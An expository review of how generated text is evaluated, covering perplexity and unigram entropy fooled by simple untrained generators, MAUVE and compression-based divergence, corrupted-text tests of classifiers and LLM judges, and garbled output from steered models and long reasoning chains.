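The examples so far are mostly loops or empty prose. Franca and Tong asked whether complete nonsense could also compete with trained models, including on unigram entropy, the usual safeguard against repetition. They built four generators from simple counts of tokens and phrases in a collection of text. The generators require no training and do not use the scorer.

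- Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common tokens, in proportion to how common each one is.
- Mirror draws the first half of a text in the same way and then copies it to make the second half.
- Periodic lists the k most common tokens from most to least frequent and starts again at the top whenever the list runs out. Every text it produces is identical.
- Phrase bank draws five-token phrases at random from the most frequent ones and strings them together.

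A text from Periodic begins:

> , the. to of and a in that- is for on s it with was

With k set to 400, a text of 1,024 tokens runs through the list about two and a half times. Franca and Tong collected 1,024 texts from each generator and from twelve trained models, and scored them with GPT-2 Large. Some of the results for OpenWebText, the collection of web pages, are below. The "conventional model" generates text from left to right, while Plaid and MDLM are diffusion models.

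| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| Conventional model | 35.3 | 5.58 |
| Mirror, 5,000 tokens | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-k IID, 64 tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 |

All four score better than MDLM on perplexity. MDLM's output is poor, with sentences like "He worked as his brother until the suicide of Kazhnere-hero", but it has grammar, which a list of common tokens does not. In a second test, on news sentences, a cycle of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for the human text.

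Unigram entropy helps detect text from some of these generators. Top-k IID and Phrase bank fall well below the range of 5.2 to 5.7 that covers most human web text. Periodic is above the range at 5.93, but people who use entropy to catch repetition look for low values and would probably read this as a sign of rich vocabulary. Mirror is at the bottom edge of the range.

### How a list of common tokens becomes predictable

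Franca and Tong attribute these scores to predictability, which a generator can achieve by matching simple word frequencies. Common tokens do lower perplexity, but they can't explain Periodic's score of 19.6, because Top-k IID uses even more common tokens and scores 99.9. The main difference is that Periodic repeats itself, and GPT-2 is very good at continuing a repeated sequence, even a random one.

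The reported scores can be used to estimate roughly how much repetition lowers the perplexity. A perplexity of 19.6 over 1,024 tokens means that the tokens' negative log-probabilities add up to about 3,050. If GPT-2 predicted all 624 repeated tokens perfectly, they would have a perplexity of 1, and the whole sum would come from the first 400 tokens, at about 7.6 each. Those 400 tokens would then have a perplexity of about 2,000, which is what one would expect for gibberish.

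Mirror provides a check on this estimate. If its copied half were perfectly predictable, its first half would have a perplexity of 40.8 squared, or about 1,660. Real repeats are slightly less predictable than that, so both figures are somewhat too high, but they are similar even though the generators work differently.

Periodic's score is therefore an average of two extremes, and the cycle's length determines the weight of each. A shorter cycle starts repeating sooner and scores lower. Franca and Tong tried other lengths, and the cycles with unigram entropies between 5.18 and 5.64 had perplexities from 4.73 to 7.14, far below human text. By the estimate above, a cycle of about 380 tokens would match human text's perplexity almost exactly.

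### Comparing whole collections

MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones instead of averaging scores for single texts. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it to measure two kinds of mismatch: the generator may produce text that people rarely write, or it may fail to produce text that people do write.

The program first uses a language model, normally GPT-2 Large, to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. It then sorts human and generated texts together into groups with similar numbers, 500 by default, and calculates what share of each collection falls into each group. If P is the human set of shares and G the generator's, the program mixes them in various proportions:

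$$W = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)G$$

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. The program measures how far each collection is from the mixture with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which would often be infinite if it compared the collections directly. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve:

$$\left(e^{-5D(G\,\|\,W)},\; e^{-5D(P\,\|\,W)}\right)$$

MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the shares are identical and approaches 0 as the overlap disappears. Suppose there are only two groups of texts. Human texts fall equally into both, and a generator's texts all fall into one. An equal mixture of human and generated texts then has shares of 75% and 25%. The divergence from this mixture is 0.29 for the generator and 0.14 for the human texts, which gives the point (0.24, 0.49) on the curve. The area under the whole curve is about 0.28, so a generator that leaves out half of what people write scores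 low even if every text it writes is good.

In tests with GPT-2, text from greedy decoding had a MAUVE score of 0.02, compared with 0.88 for pure sampling and 0.94 for nucleus sampling. Pillutla and colleagues also asked crowd workers which of two texts seemed more human-like, and used the answers to rank eight combinations of model size and sampling method. The rank correlation with this ordering was 0.95 for MAUVE and 0.81 for a measure based on generative perplexity.

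MAUVE depends on a language model to represent the texts. Franca and Tong add a measure that doesn't, called Jeffreys coding divergence. A compression program works by predicting what comes next, so one that has adapted to one kind of text compresses another kind less well. Franca and Tong fit one compressor to 512 human texts and another to 512 generated texts, then freeze both. On fresh texts of each kind, they count how many more bits per byte the mismatched compressor needs than the matching one, and average the two results. A score of zero means that neither compressor has an advantage.

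| Source of text | MAUVE (higher is better) | Coding divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conventional model | 0.925 | 0.113 |
| Plaid | 0.896 | 0.080 |
| RePlaid | 0.871 | 0.136 |
| MDLM | 0.827 | 0.117 |
| LangFlow | 0.818 | 0.179 |
| CoBit-M | 0.307 | 0.456 |
| Phrase bank | 0.010 | 0.884 |
| Mirror | 0.006 | 0.479 |
| Periodic | 0.004 | 3.972 |
| Top-k IID | 0.004 | 4.783 |

On both measures, all four untrained generators do worse than every trained model. The margin is wide on MAUVE, but on coding divergence Mirror is only slightly worse than CoBit-M. The compressor looks back at most two and a half bytes, so it can hardly detect that a text contains the same 512 tokens twice. Mirror scores better than two trained models on a third measure, which compares short sequences of letters.

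The measures agree less about which trained model is best. The conventional model leads on MAUVE, Plaid on coding divergence, and LangFlow and RePlaid on other measures. The measures disagree more on the news sentences, where LangFlow has a MAUVE of 0.009, hardly better than the untrained generators' 0.004, but comes first on the comparison of letter sequences. A MAUVE close to zero therefore doesn't prove that text is nonsense.

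Some of this disagreement comes from how the measures represent text. Franca and Tong computed four distances, including MAUVE, from the representations of five language models. Changing the distance hardly affected the rankings, but changing the language model could move one generator, ELF-M, from second place to ninth. The number of texts also matters. Every trained model had a higher MAUVE with 128 texts than with 1,024, and one fell from fourth place to eighth as the number rose. Published MAUVE scores are comparable only if the researchers used the same number of texts and the same representation.

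### Rankings that depend on the settings

Pynadath and colleagues reversed the ranking of MDLM, Duo and CANDI with small temperature changes, none larger than 0.1.

| Temperatures (MDLM, Duo, CANDI) | Entropies at 128 steps | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.925, 1.0, 0.875 | 5.53, 5.42, 5.27 | CANDI |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.925 | 5.67, 5.28, 5.45 | Duo |
| 0.9, 1.0, 0.95 | 5.33, 5.53, 5.57 | MDLM |

All nine entropies are within the range of most human web text, so a reader would not notice anything unusual in them. But each model has the lowest entropy once, which probably gives it an advantage in perplexity.

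The number of steps a diffusion model takes has a similar effect. Franca and Tong found that with more steps, the perplexities of CoBit-M and ELF-B fell below that of human text, while a measure based on hand-picked features of the writing showed both models' output moving further from human text. CoBit-M's texts became more alike, and ELF-B repeated more words within each text. Someone who looked only at perplexity would conclude that the extra steps had improved the output.

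### Does good text score near human text?

Repetitive text often has lower perplexity than ordinary text, and noise often has higher, as the two-sided reading predicts. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-2 to write practice material for another model and compared several ways of rewarding them. They then scored samples from each with the original GPT-2. Real web text had a perplexity of 25.4. A generator rewarded for low perplexity scored 5.8, and nearly half of its four-token sequences were repeats. Another, rewarded for how much the other model learned from the latest batch alone, drifted towards noise and scored 169.7, with almost no repetition.

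Distances from the human score are easier to interpret as ratios than as differences. In Holtzman and colleagues' results, human text has eight times the perplexity of greedy output, while pure sampling has less than twice the perplexity of human text. The differences are nearly equal, with greedy decoding 10.9 points below human text and pure sampling 10.4 points above it. Because perplexity can't go below 1, even the most repetitive text is only a few points below a low human score.

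The human score used for comparison also has to come from similar text. With GPT-2 Large as the scorer, Franca and Tong measured a perplexity of 17.1 for web pages and 56.9 for the much shorter news samples, and many of the short Wikipedia passages scored in the hundreds. An evaluator who compared a chatbot's one-line answers with the score for full web pages would mistake most of the answers for noise.

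Scores close to the human one are harder to interpret. Holtzman and colleagues could adjust several sampling methods to match human perplexity, but noted that some of the resulting text was incoherent. Pillutla and colleagues built a generator to exploit this. It draws the first 15% of a text at random from the entire vocabulary, then chooses each further token to keep the perplexity of the text so far as close as possible to that of human writing. Its perplexity was within 0.05 of the human score, while that of nucleus sampling was off by 1.54. It would therefore rank first under the two-sided reading, but its MAUVE was 0.06, against 0.94 for nucleus sampling.

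The 400-token cycle is a simpler counterexample because it was designed without using the scorer. Its perplexity is only 15% above that of human web text, closer than that of any trained model except CoBit-M. Checking both perplexity and unigram entropy for values that are too high or too low would catch it, since its entropy of 5.93 is too high. The same check would catch the shorter cycles, whose entropy looks normal but whose perplexity is far too low.

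Mirror is harder to exclude because a perplexity cutoff strict enough to reject its score of 40.8 would also reject seven of the twelve trained models, including RePlaid, which has the second-best average rank on the collection measures. Perplexity is more informative among trained models alone, where lower scores went with higher ratings from one model judge. It is therefore more useful for comparing similar models than for showing that an unfamiliar generator writes readable text.

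A very low or very high perplexity is therefore a good reason to look at a text, but a perplexity near that of human text is weak evidence that the text is sound. The probabilities of individual tokens can reveal problems that don't show up in the average. In a plot by Holtzman and colleagues, the probabilities of human text rise and fall sharply throughout the passage, while those of a beam-search loop stay close to 1. The 400-token cycle should show a third pattern, with very low probabilities for most of the first 400 tokens and then a sudden jump to nearly 1.

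## Experiments that show corrupted text to model judges

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is only loosely related to how good it is. Evaluators use trained classifiers and model judges to try to measure quality directly. Researchers test these tools by damaging a good text in a known way and checking whether its score falls, as Wang and colleagues did with perplexity. Nobody has to rate the texts by hand, because the damage makes the copy worse than the original.

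He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, fail a metric if it doesn't score the damaged texts below the originals. They also expect scores to fall as damage increases, so a text missing a fifth of its length should score lower than one missing a tenth. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for model judges, also includes changes that shouldn't affect the score, such as extra blank lines or a faithful paraphrase, to detect judges that mark down anything unfamiliar. *MAWILE* (2026), a similar toolkit, can alter the judge's instructions as well as the text.

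Suppose a judge rates fluency and coherence from 1 to 5, and the original text is "The library closes at six on Fridays. After that, members can return books through a slot beside the door. Staff empty it every morning." A reliable judge should give roughly these scores.

| Change to the text | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Blank lines between the sentences | 5 | 5 |
| "Six" becomes "nine" | 5 | 5 |
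| Sentences in reverse order | 5 | 2 |
| Last sentence appears five times | 2 | 2 |
| All words in random order | 1 | 1 |

The wrong closing time doesn't lower either score, because neither fluency nor coherence depends on truth. Reversing the sentences lowers only the coherence score, since each sentence still reads well. The fluency score for the repeated sentence is debatable, because only some definitions of fluency cover repetition.

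### Classifiers that accept word salad

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested a classifier made by further training RoBERTa, a language model in the BERT family. They gave it pairs of sentences from the MNLI test to classify by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically. One sentence became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and the classifier still labeled it as implied by the first sentence, though the probability it gave that label fell from 0.99 to 0.97.

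Across the test, the classifier kept its original answer for 79% of the sorted sentences, whereas random answers would have matched a third of the time. Its average confidence was about 95%. Crowd workers marked 94% of a sample of sorted sentences as incomprehensible, compared with 8% of undamaged ones. Classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained only on shuffled sentences did nearly as well on normal sentences as those trained in the usual way, so the task evidently required little knowledge of word order.

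The original classifier accepted word salad because its training labels covered only the relation between two sentences. It had no label for marking the second one as gibberish, and its confidence did not measure whether the sentences were readable. When Gupta and colleagues trained models to reject word salad, the models learned to do so without losing accuracy on normal text.

Much larger models have since replaced the ones tested in that experiment. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran similar tests on eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains when the text is damaged. If guessing gives 33% accuracy and a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the model keeps 27 points of its 57-point advantage, or 47%.

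Four open models kept between 32% and 52% of their advantage on MNLI when the words of both sentences were shuffled. They kept at most 27% on ANLI, a harder test whose creators asked people to write sentences that would fool strong models, and the two OLMo 3 models scored near or below chance on two of its three parts.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the difference to shortcuts in MNLI. People who wrote its contradictions often used words like "not", so a model can guess the answer from one word in any position. To check whether the models had instead remembered the questions from their training data, the researchers tested them on 368 new items based on text from September 2026 or later, this time with the nouns removed. All eight models kept more of their performance on items written in the style of MNLI than on items without its telltale words. A model may therefore answer correctly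 about scrambled text only because one useful word remains.

The damage did affect the models' answers. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI questions, up from 52% on intact text. But someone who saw only one of those answers couldn't tell that the question was damaged. Neither experiment had the models judge whether the text was readable, which is the task model judges perform.

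### Blind spots in older quality metrics

After these classifiers and before today's judges, researchers developed metrics that used language models to score quality. He et al. tested about a dozen of them, including MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts. In each passage of about 256 tokens, they replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones. MAUVE normally uses GPT-2 to represent the texts, and with that model the effect on the score depended almost entirely on where the random tokens were. With RoBERTa, the score collapsed regardless of their position.

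| Position of the ten random tokens | MAUVE using GPT-2 | MAUVE using RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|
| No damage | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

MAUVE represents each text by a language model's internal state at the final token, and GPT-2's state there mostly reflects the words just before it. Damage at the start of a text therefore barely changes the score, while ten bad tokens at the end lower it to the level of Franca and Tong's generators of meaningless text. The problem is still relevant because Franca and Tong used GPT-2 Large to compute MAUVE in 2026.

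UniEval asks a trained model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary is coherent, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. He and colleagues replaced the summaries with a short statement that summarized nothing and only said the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905, while ROUGE-L, an older metric that counts words shared with a human summary, fell from 0.286 to 0.126.

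Every version of BARTScore, which is based on the probabilities a model gives to a text, failed the repetition test, as did perplexity. Some versions of BERTScore, which compares a text with a human reference, failed to penalize summaries cut short. Perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 25.6 for real Wikipedia passages but 4.5 for random strings of the ten most common four-word phrases.

He et al. also found that smaller scorers gave better scores to text from related models. GPT-2 Small gave a lower perplexity to text from a version of itself than to text from larger GPT-2 models, whereas a separate scorer, OPT-2.7b, ranked the largest model's text best.

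### What GPT-3.5 counted as fluent

A model judge can follow a written definition of the quality it is rating more flexibly than any of those metrics could. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG means natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges stick to the definition. They used GPT-4 to damage each of 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables in 18 ways. GPT-3.5 then rated the originals and the damaged versions on 11 criteria, including fluency.

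| Damage | Average fall in fluency score |
|---|---:|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 2.97 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 |
| Unusual word order ("Brian Josh will call") | 1.30 |
| Repetition | 0.20 |
| Sentences reordered | 0.17 |

The prompt's definition of fluency required text to be "non-repetitive" and listed duplication as a fault, but repetition hardly changed the score. Human annotators ignored it too. After discussing this with the annotators, the researchers concluded that repetition is so common that people easily overlook it.

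The repetition was mild, however. In the printed example, a summary says someone can get a tablet "cheaper at a lower price" and that a friend will "call and ring up" another. Many readers would call this padding within a sentence a small fault, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3.5 would give a good mark to the output of a model stuck in a loop.

The fluency score for contradictory facts is harder to justify. Changing a summary to say that Apple is the best brand, when the source says the opposite, leaves it just as easy to read, but lowered its fluency score by 2.80 points. Reordering the sentences, which was meant to damage coherence, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15. GPT-4 was better at penalizing the intended faults, but grammar and contradictions had more effect on its scores for unrelated criteria. Both models are now several generations old, so the size of these errors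 is weak evidence about current judges.

### One small judge in four languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) showed a judge an original answer and a damaged copy side by side and asked which was better. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. KC damaged answers in five ways: cutting off the end, reordering sentences, changing numbers, deleting names and repeating sentences to make the answer longer. Each pair appeared twice, with the order swapped, because some judges favour whichever text comes first.

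KC reports separate results only for the repeated sentences. The combined error rates for the other four kinds of damage can be calculated from the totals, assuming the judge never called a tie.

| Language | Errors on repeated sentences | Errors on other damage | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 7.5% | 21% | 37% |
| Hindi | 25% | 14% | 33% |
| Arabic | 17.5% | 24% | 36% |
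| Swahili | 17.5% | 38% | 52% |

In every language but Hindi, the judge handled repeated sentences better than the other kinds of damage. This is consistent with the GPT-3.5 result, because a whole repeated sentence is easier to spot than a redundant phrase, especially with the original alongside. The differences between languages are less certain, because each figure for repetition comes from 40 judgements of only ten original answers. The judge made 3 errors in English and 10 in Hindi.

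The judge appears to perform worse in Swahili overall. It chose the original text 66% of the time, compared with 83.5% in Hindi, and more than half of its Swahili verdicts changed when the texts swapped places. It didn't consistently favour either position, so the changes look more like noise than a fixed bias.

The same totals show that swapping the order can reveal a judge's mistakes. In English, the judge was right in both orders for 63 of 100 pairs and changed its verdict for the other 37, so it was never wrong in both. The same was true in Hindi. An evaluator who discarded every verdict that changed would have made no mistakes in those languages, but would have had no verdict for about a third of the pairs. In Swahili, 8 of the 48 unchanged verdicts would still have been wrong.

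Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. An answer without digits has no numbers to change, and an answer with only one sentence has no sentences to reorder. KC's program uses capital letters as one clue to find names, but Hindi and Arabic have none. If unchanged answers stayed in the test, the judge sometimes had to choose between two identical texts, so neither choice was wrong.

### Ratings of meaningless text

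Mild damage is hard to detect, so judges that miss it might still be good at recognizing complete nonsense. Franca and Tong asked four model judges to compare full-length texts from trained models, from real web pages and from their four generators of meaningless text. The judges considered readability, coherence, naturalness and overall quality, and could choose either text or call both good or both bad. They saw each pair in both orders.

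Franca and Tong turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Every source starts at 1500 and takes points from the sources it beats, with more points for an unexpected win. A tie counts as half a win. A source with a 400-point lead should win about ten times out of eleven. Ratings from different judges aren't on the same scale, so only the order and spread within a column are meaningful.

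| Source of text | Nemotron | DeepSeek | MiniMax-M3 | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real web text | 2553 | 2091 | 1699 | 1555 |
| Plaid | 2026 | 1761 | 1532 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 1817 | 1536 | 1488 | 1628 |
| Conventional model | 1681 | 1555 | 1478 | 1511 |
| MDLM | 1505 | 1450 | 1489 | 1406 |
| Duo | 1447 | 1472 | 1502 | 1451 |
| Phrase bank | 1294 | 1343 | 1469 | – |
| Mirror | 727 | 1220 | 1482 | – |
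| Top-k IID | 709 | 1258 | 1503 | – |
| Periodic | 679 | 1271 | 1483 | – |

Franca and Tong used Nemotron, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano as judges, and all three ranked the four meaningless generators below all twelve trained models. Nemotron ranked the Periodic generator last, even though its output, a list of common tokens, has nearly the same perplexity as real web text. Perplexity and Nemotron's ratings ranked the trained models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation fell to 0.46 when the meaningless generators were included. A judge is therefore most useful when text is predictable but meaningless.

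MiniMax-M3 called 93% of its comparisons a tie, nearly always because it rated both texts as bad. Those ratings may be fair, since much of the trained models' output is poor, but they are useless for ranking, and a string of random common words ended up above the conventional model. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano each called 58% of their comparisons a tie, and Nemotron called 22% a tie. An evaluator who wants a ranking could remove the tie options, but the judge would then have to pick a winner between two texts that might be equally bad.

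Franca and Tong also asked nine people to compare the trained models' output and real web text. The study left out the meaningless generators because people would recognize them at once, so it doesn't test how well people detect nonsense. The raters saw only the first 35 words of each text, and the final ratings are based on 300 comparisons. The raters' ranking of the trained models correlated with Nemotron's at 0.67, and ELF-M and Plaid were the top two in both rankings.

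The raters also placed those two models above real web text. ELF-M's lead of 73 points corresponds to winning about 60% of the time, but it could easily be chance, because each source had only 41 to 49 comparisons and each pair of sources only about four. Nemotron, which read the full texts of up to 1,024 tokens, rated real text so far above Plaid that real text should win about 95% of the time. The raters' excerpts probably explain much of the difference between their ratings and Nemotron's, because a model can write a good opening and become incoherent later, and a web page may begin in the middle of a sentence.

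### How the prompt defines disfluency

Nemotron and the other judges rated several qualities at once. Researchers who want a score for fluency alone have to tell the judge what counts as fluency, and two published prompts define it differently.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used GPT-4o mini as a judge to check whether a method for making models less toxic also made their writing worse. They told the judge to score text 0, 1 or 2, ignoring relevance, informativeness and coherence with the wider context. A 0 means highly unnatural text, such as text that is "incomprehensible or repetitive", while a 1 allows noticeable errors or awkward phrasing.

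In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate text from 1 to 5. They instructed it to lower the score for stray symbols and corrupted markup that disrupt reading, but not for false claims, casual language or an abrupt ending. Text with a few slips that a reader can pass over still earns a 4, while a 3 is for text with problems that make the reader slow down or reread.

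Under either prompt, a false but well-written sentence about the Danube should get full marks and word salad should get the lowest mark. Goyal and colleagues' judge should give a 0 to "The museum opens at nine" written three times in a row, but the text's score under the other prompt is less clear. Anand and colleagues gave a human rater a similar scale with a list of typical faults, which includes broken grammar, disjointed flow and garbled stretches but not repetition. A rater who follows the list closely could find little wrong with the museum text.

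The same problem arises with truncated text. In KC's test, a judge makes an error if it prefers an answer whose ending is missing. But a judge following the prompt by Anand and colleagues should not penalize the missing ending, so it could fail KC's test by following its instructions. A fluency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge's prompt.

A model judge may not follow the definition of fluency in its prompt. Hu and colleagues described fluency to GPT-3.5 in five ways, from a bare "whether the target is fluent" to a detailed list of faults, and the scores were almost the same each time. Even with no criterion, the model was sensitive to the same grammatical errors and contradictions. Hu and colleagues suspect that it relied on a meaning of "fluency" it had already learned. Human annotators' ratings did change with the description.

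Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, made a more drastic change by reversing the criteria for judging answers to health questions, so that a pass should have become a fail and vice versa. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% from another. A different model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may not have been exact opposites. Stronger judges may follow instructions more closely than GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B. Anyone relying on a particular prompt can test whether the judge follows it by changing one rule and checking whether the right scores change.

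### Repeatability and validity

Researchers often support a judge's scores by showing that the judge gives the same scores when run again. Goyal and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same 250 outputs. The scores matched 87.6% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.77. The scores were fairly repeatable, but not perfectly so even with the judge's temperature set to zero.

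Repeatability is different from validity, which is whether the score measures what it is supposed to. High repeatability proves little about validity, since a judge that gave every text a 2 would match itself every time. Low repeatability does rule out high validity for single scores, because a verdict that changes from run to run can't always be right.

In another experiment, Bagaria and colleagues tested validity by changing the answer while keeping the criterion fixed. For each of about 500 health questions, they had a model write one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge should have passed one and failed the other, but it did so in only 37.7% of the pairs. Rerunning the judge would not have revealed this problem if it had given the same verdicts again.

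Agreement with people is better evidence of validity. In a check on 60 pairs of texts, Anand and colleagues found that human ratings favored the same kind of output as their judge in every comparison, although the human ratings had more ties and smaller gaps. But human ratings can be wrong too. GPT-3.5 and the human annotators both gave repetition little weight, contrary to the definition they had been given.

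Deliberately damaging text avoids that problem because researchers know the right answer from how they made the text. But it tests judges only on the faults that a researcher thought to introduce, which are often cruder than the ones models produce. KC acknowledges that BabelJudge leaves out subtle changes of style and small factual errors, so a judge could pass every test in the set and still miss them.

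## Garbled output from models in training, steering and long use

A model can break down when someone alters its internal workings, when training rewards flawed output, or when it writes or talks for a long time. Researchers who damage a text on purpose know which copy is worse, but when a model breaks down by itself, they don't know in advance which texts should score badly. To find out whether a measure detects the breakdown, they have to compare it with other measures and with the judgement of human readers.

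### Steered models

Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to these numbers as the model writes, multiplied by a strength that the user chooses. The pattern is usually the average difference between the activations for text that shows some trait and those for text that doesn't.

Steering a model too strongly makes its writing less coherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards and away from six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "hallucination" (making things up). GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the persona and how coherent it was. Coherence fell at high strengths in both directions, but sooner and more steeply when the researchers amplified a persona than when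 they suppressed it.

They then ran the checks that steering studies usually rely on, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the models' writing was already incoherent. IFEval scores fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths.

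Perplexity, as scored by the unsteered model, roughly tracked the collapse in coherence in Llama, rising sharply when the researchers amplified a persona. In Qwen, it rose about as much when they suppressed a persona as when they amplified it, although amplifying damaged coherence more. Someone who tested only Llama might have concluded that perplexity gives adequate warning.

Izawa and colleagues define the coherence score as clarity, lack of confusion and absence of hallucinations, so a fluent answer full of invented facts can lose points without being garbled. This flaw probably matters most for the hallucination persona and is less likely to explain the collapse in the other five.

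MMLU scores probably stayed stable because a multiple-choice answer requires little more than a letter, and a model may still choose the right one when it can no longer write a sound paragraph. Izawa and colleagues also used greedy decoding for MMLU but sampled the rated answers at a temperature of 1, which made errors in them more likely.

### Counting distinct words

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, made the same objection to MMLU and looked for a better measure that needs little compute. They compared three steering methods with plain prompting and with further training as ways to make a model write about a chosen subject, such as carrots, in response to a general request like "Tell a story". They tested four open models, each in base and chat-trained versions, and had a larger model, OLMo 2 32B, rate the fluency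 of the results as 0, 1 or 2.

To check the judge, the researchers rated about 1,200 of the texts without knowing which method had produced each one. Their fluency marks matched the judge's on 1,004 texts, differed by one point on 169 and by two on 15. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.62. The researchers agreed with one another more closely, with an average kappa of 0.82 across all the qualities they rated, though that figure comes from only 30 texts.

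They then compared the judge's fluency scores with two measures that take little compute. The rank correlation was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. That sentence has six distinct words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. The ratio falls to 0.3 when the sentence appears twice and to 0.06 when it appears ten times.

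Perplexity failed partly because such loops are predictable and so have low perplexity. A rank correlation of zero doesn't rule out that good text has medium perplexity, between loops and noise, because that pattern can also produce no overall trend. But some texts with high perplexity were good. For example, a model that had received further training described a sound as "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". This is fluent, but the wording is unusual, which raises its perplexity.

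The distinct-word ratio did well because repetition was the main fault in these texts. But it would give a perfect score to "Lantern the seven quickly because harbour of argues", because no word is repeated. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because writers reuse words like "the" and "of", so it should only be used to compare texts of similar length. Macocco and colleagues limited their texts to 100 tokens.

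The correlation of 0.81 also comes from averages for 48 combinations of model and method, each covering thousands of texts. It shows that the ratio can rank methods by how much they harm fluency, but it is much weaker evidence that the ratio can pick out one bad text. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage.

In their experiments, steering barely affected the chat-trained models, which stayed fluent and mostly did not write about the chosen subject. Izawa and colleagues did get garbled text from chat-trained models, probably because they kept raising the steering strength until the output broke down. A finding that steering leaves fluency intact may therefore hold only at the strengths tested.

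### Random tokens in the middle of reasoning

Steering often damages a whole answer, but a model can also produce a single piece of nonsense and then continue normally. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a small model from Zyphra that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. One chain was working through the brackets in a logical expression when a Chinese character appeared between "Then outer parentheses" and "might not be needed". Other chains contained a stray character from another script or an unused placeholder reserved in the model's vocabulary.

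Washbourne and colleagues call these episodes gibberish and distinguish them from failures such as loops, which usually persist once they begin. They found that where stray tokens appeared, the three most likely tokens typically had a combined probability of about 70%, and the most likely one was a sensible continuation, often "the". The model had randomly sampled one of the many improbable tokens instead, the same kind of error that degrades text from pure sampling.

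Long reasoning makes such accidents more common. Suppose the senseless tokens have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000 at each position. The chance of drawing at least one is then about 16% in a chain of 17,600 tokens, about the median length in one stage of ZAYA1's training, and 0.4% in a 400-token answer. Real stray tokens cluster where the model's predictions are uncertain, but length has the same effect.

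A reader can skip over one stray character, and the model mostly does too. The danger comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes whatever it wrote in the successful attempts more likely. If a chain of thought contains a stray token and still reaches the right answer, that token becomes more likely too.

*CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, describes the same process. Gibberish usually leads to lower rewards, so it became rarer early in training. Later it could increase again, once some attempts containing it had succeeded. This was especially a problem when the model worked as an agent, fixing software over many steps.

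### Why an average misses a stray token

Perplexity is a poor way to find these tokens because it averages over the whole text. In the earlier example, a token whose probability dropped from 0.25 to 0.0001 raised the perplexity of a hundred-token text by about 8%. In a 400-token text, the same drop adds only ln(0.25/0.0001)/400, or 0.0196, to the average negative log-probability, which raises perplexity by about 2%.

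One stray token would raise the perplexity of a 400-token text by about 2%, but sound texts differ by that much too often for the rise to serve as a warning. In a chain of 17,600 tokens, the same token would raise perplexity by only 0.04%. Doubling the perplexity of the 400-token text would take about 35 such tokens, nearly a tenth of the text.

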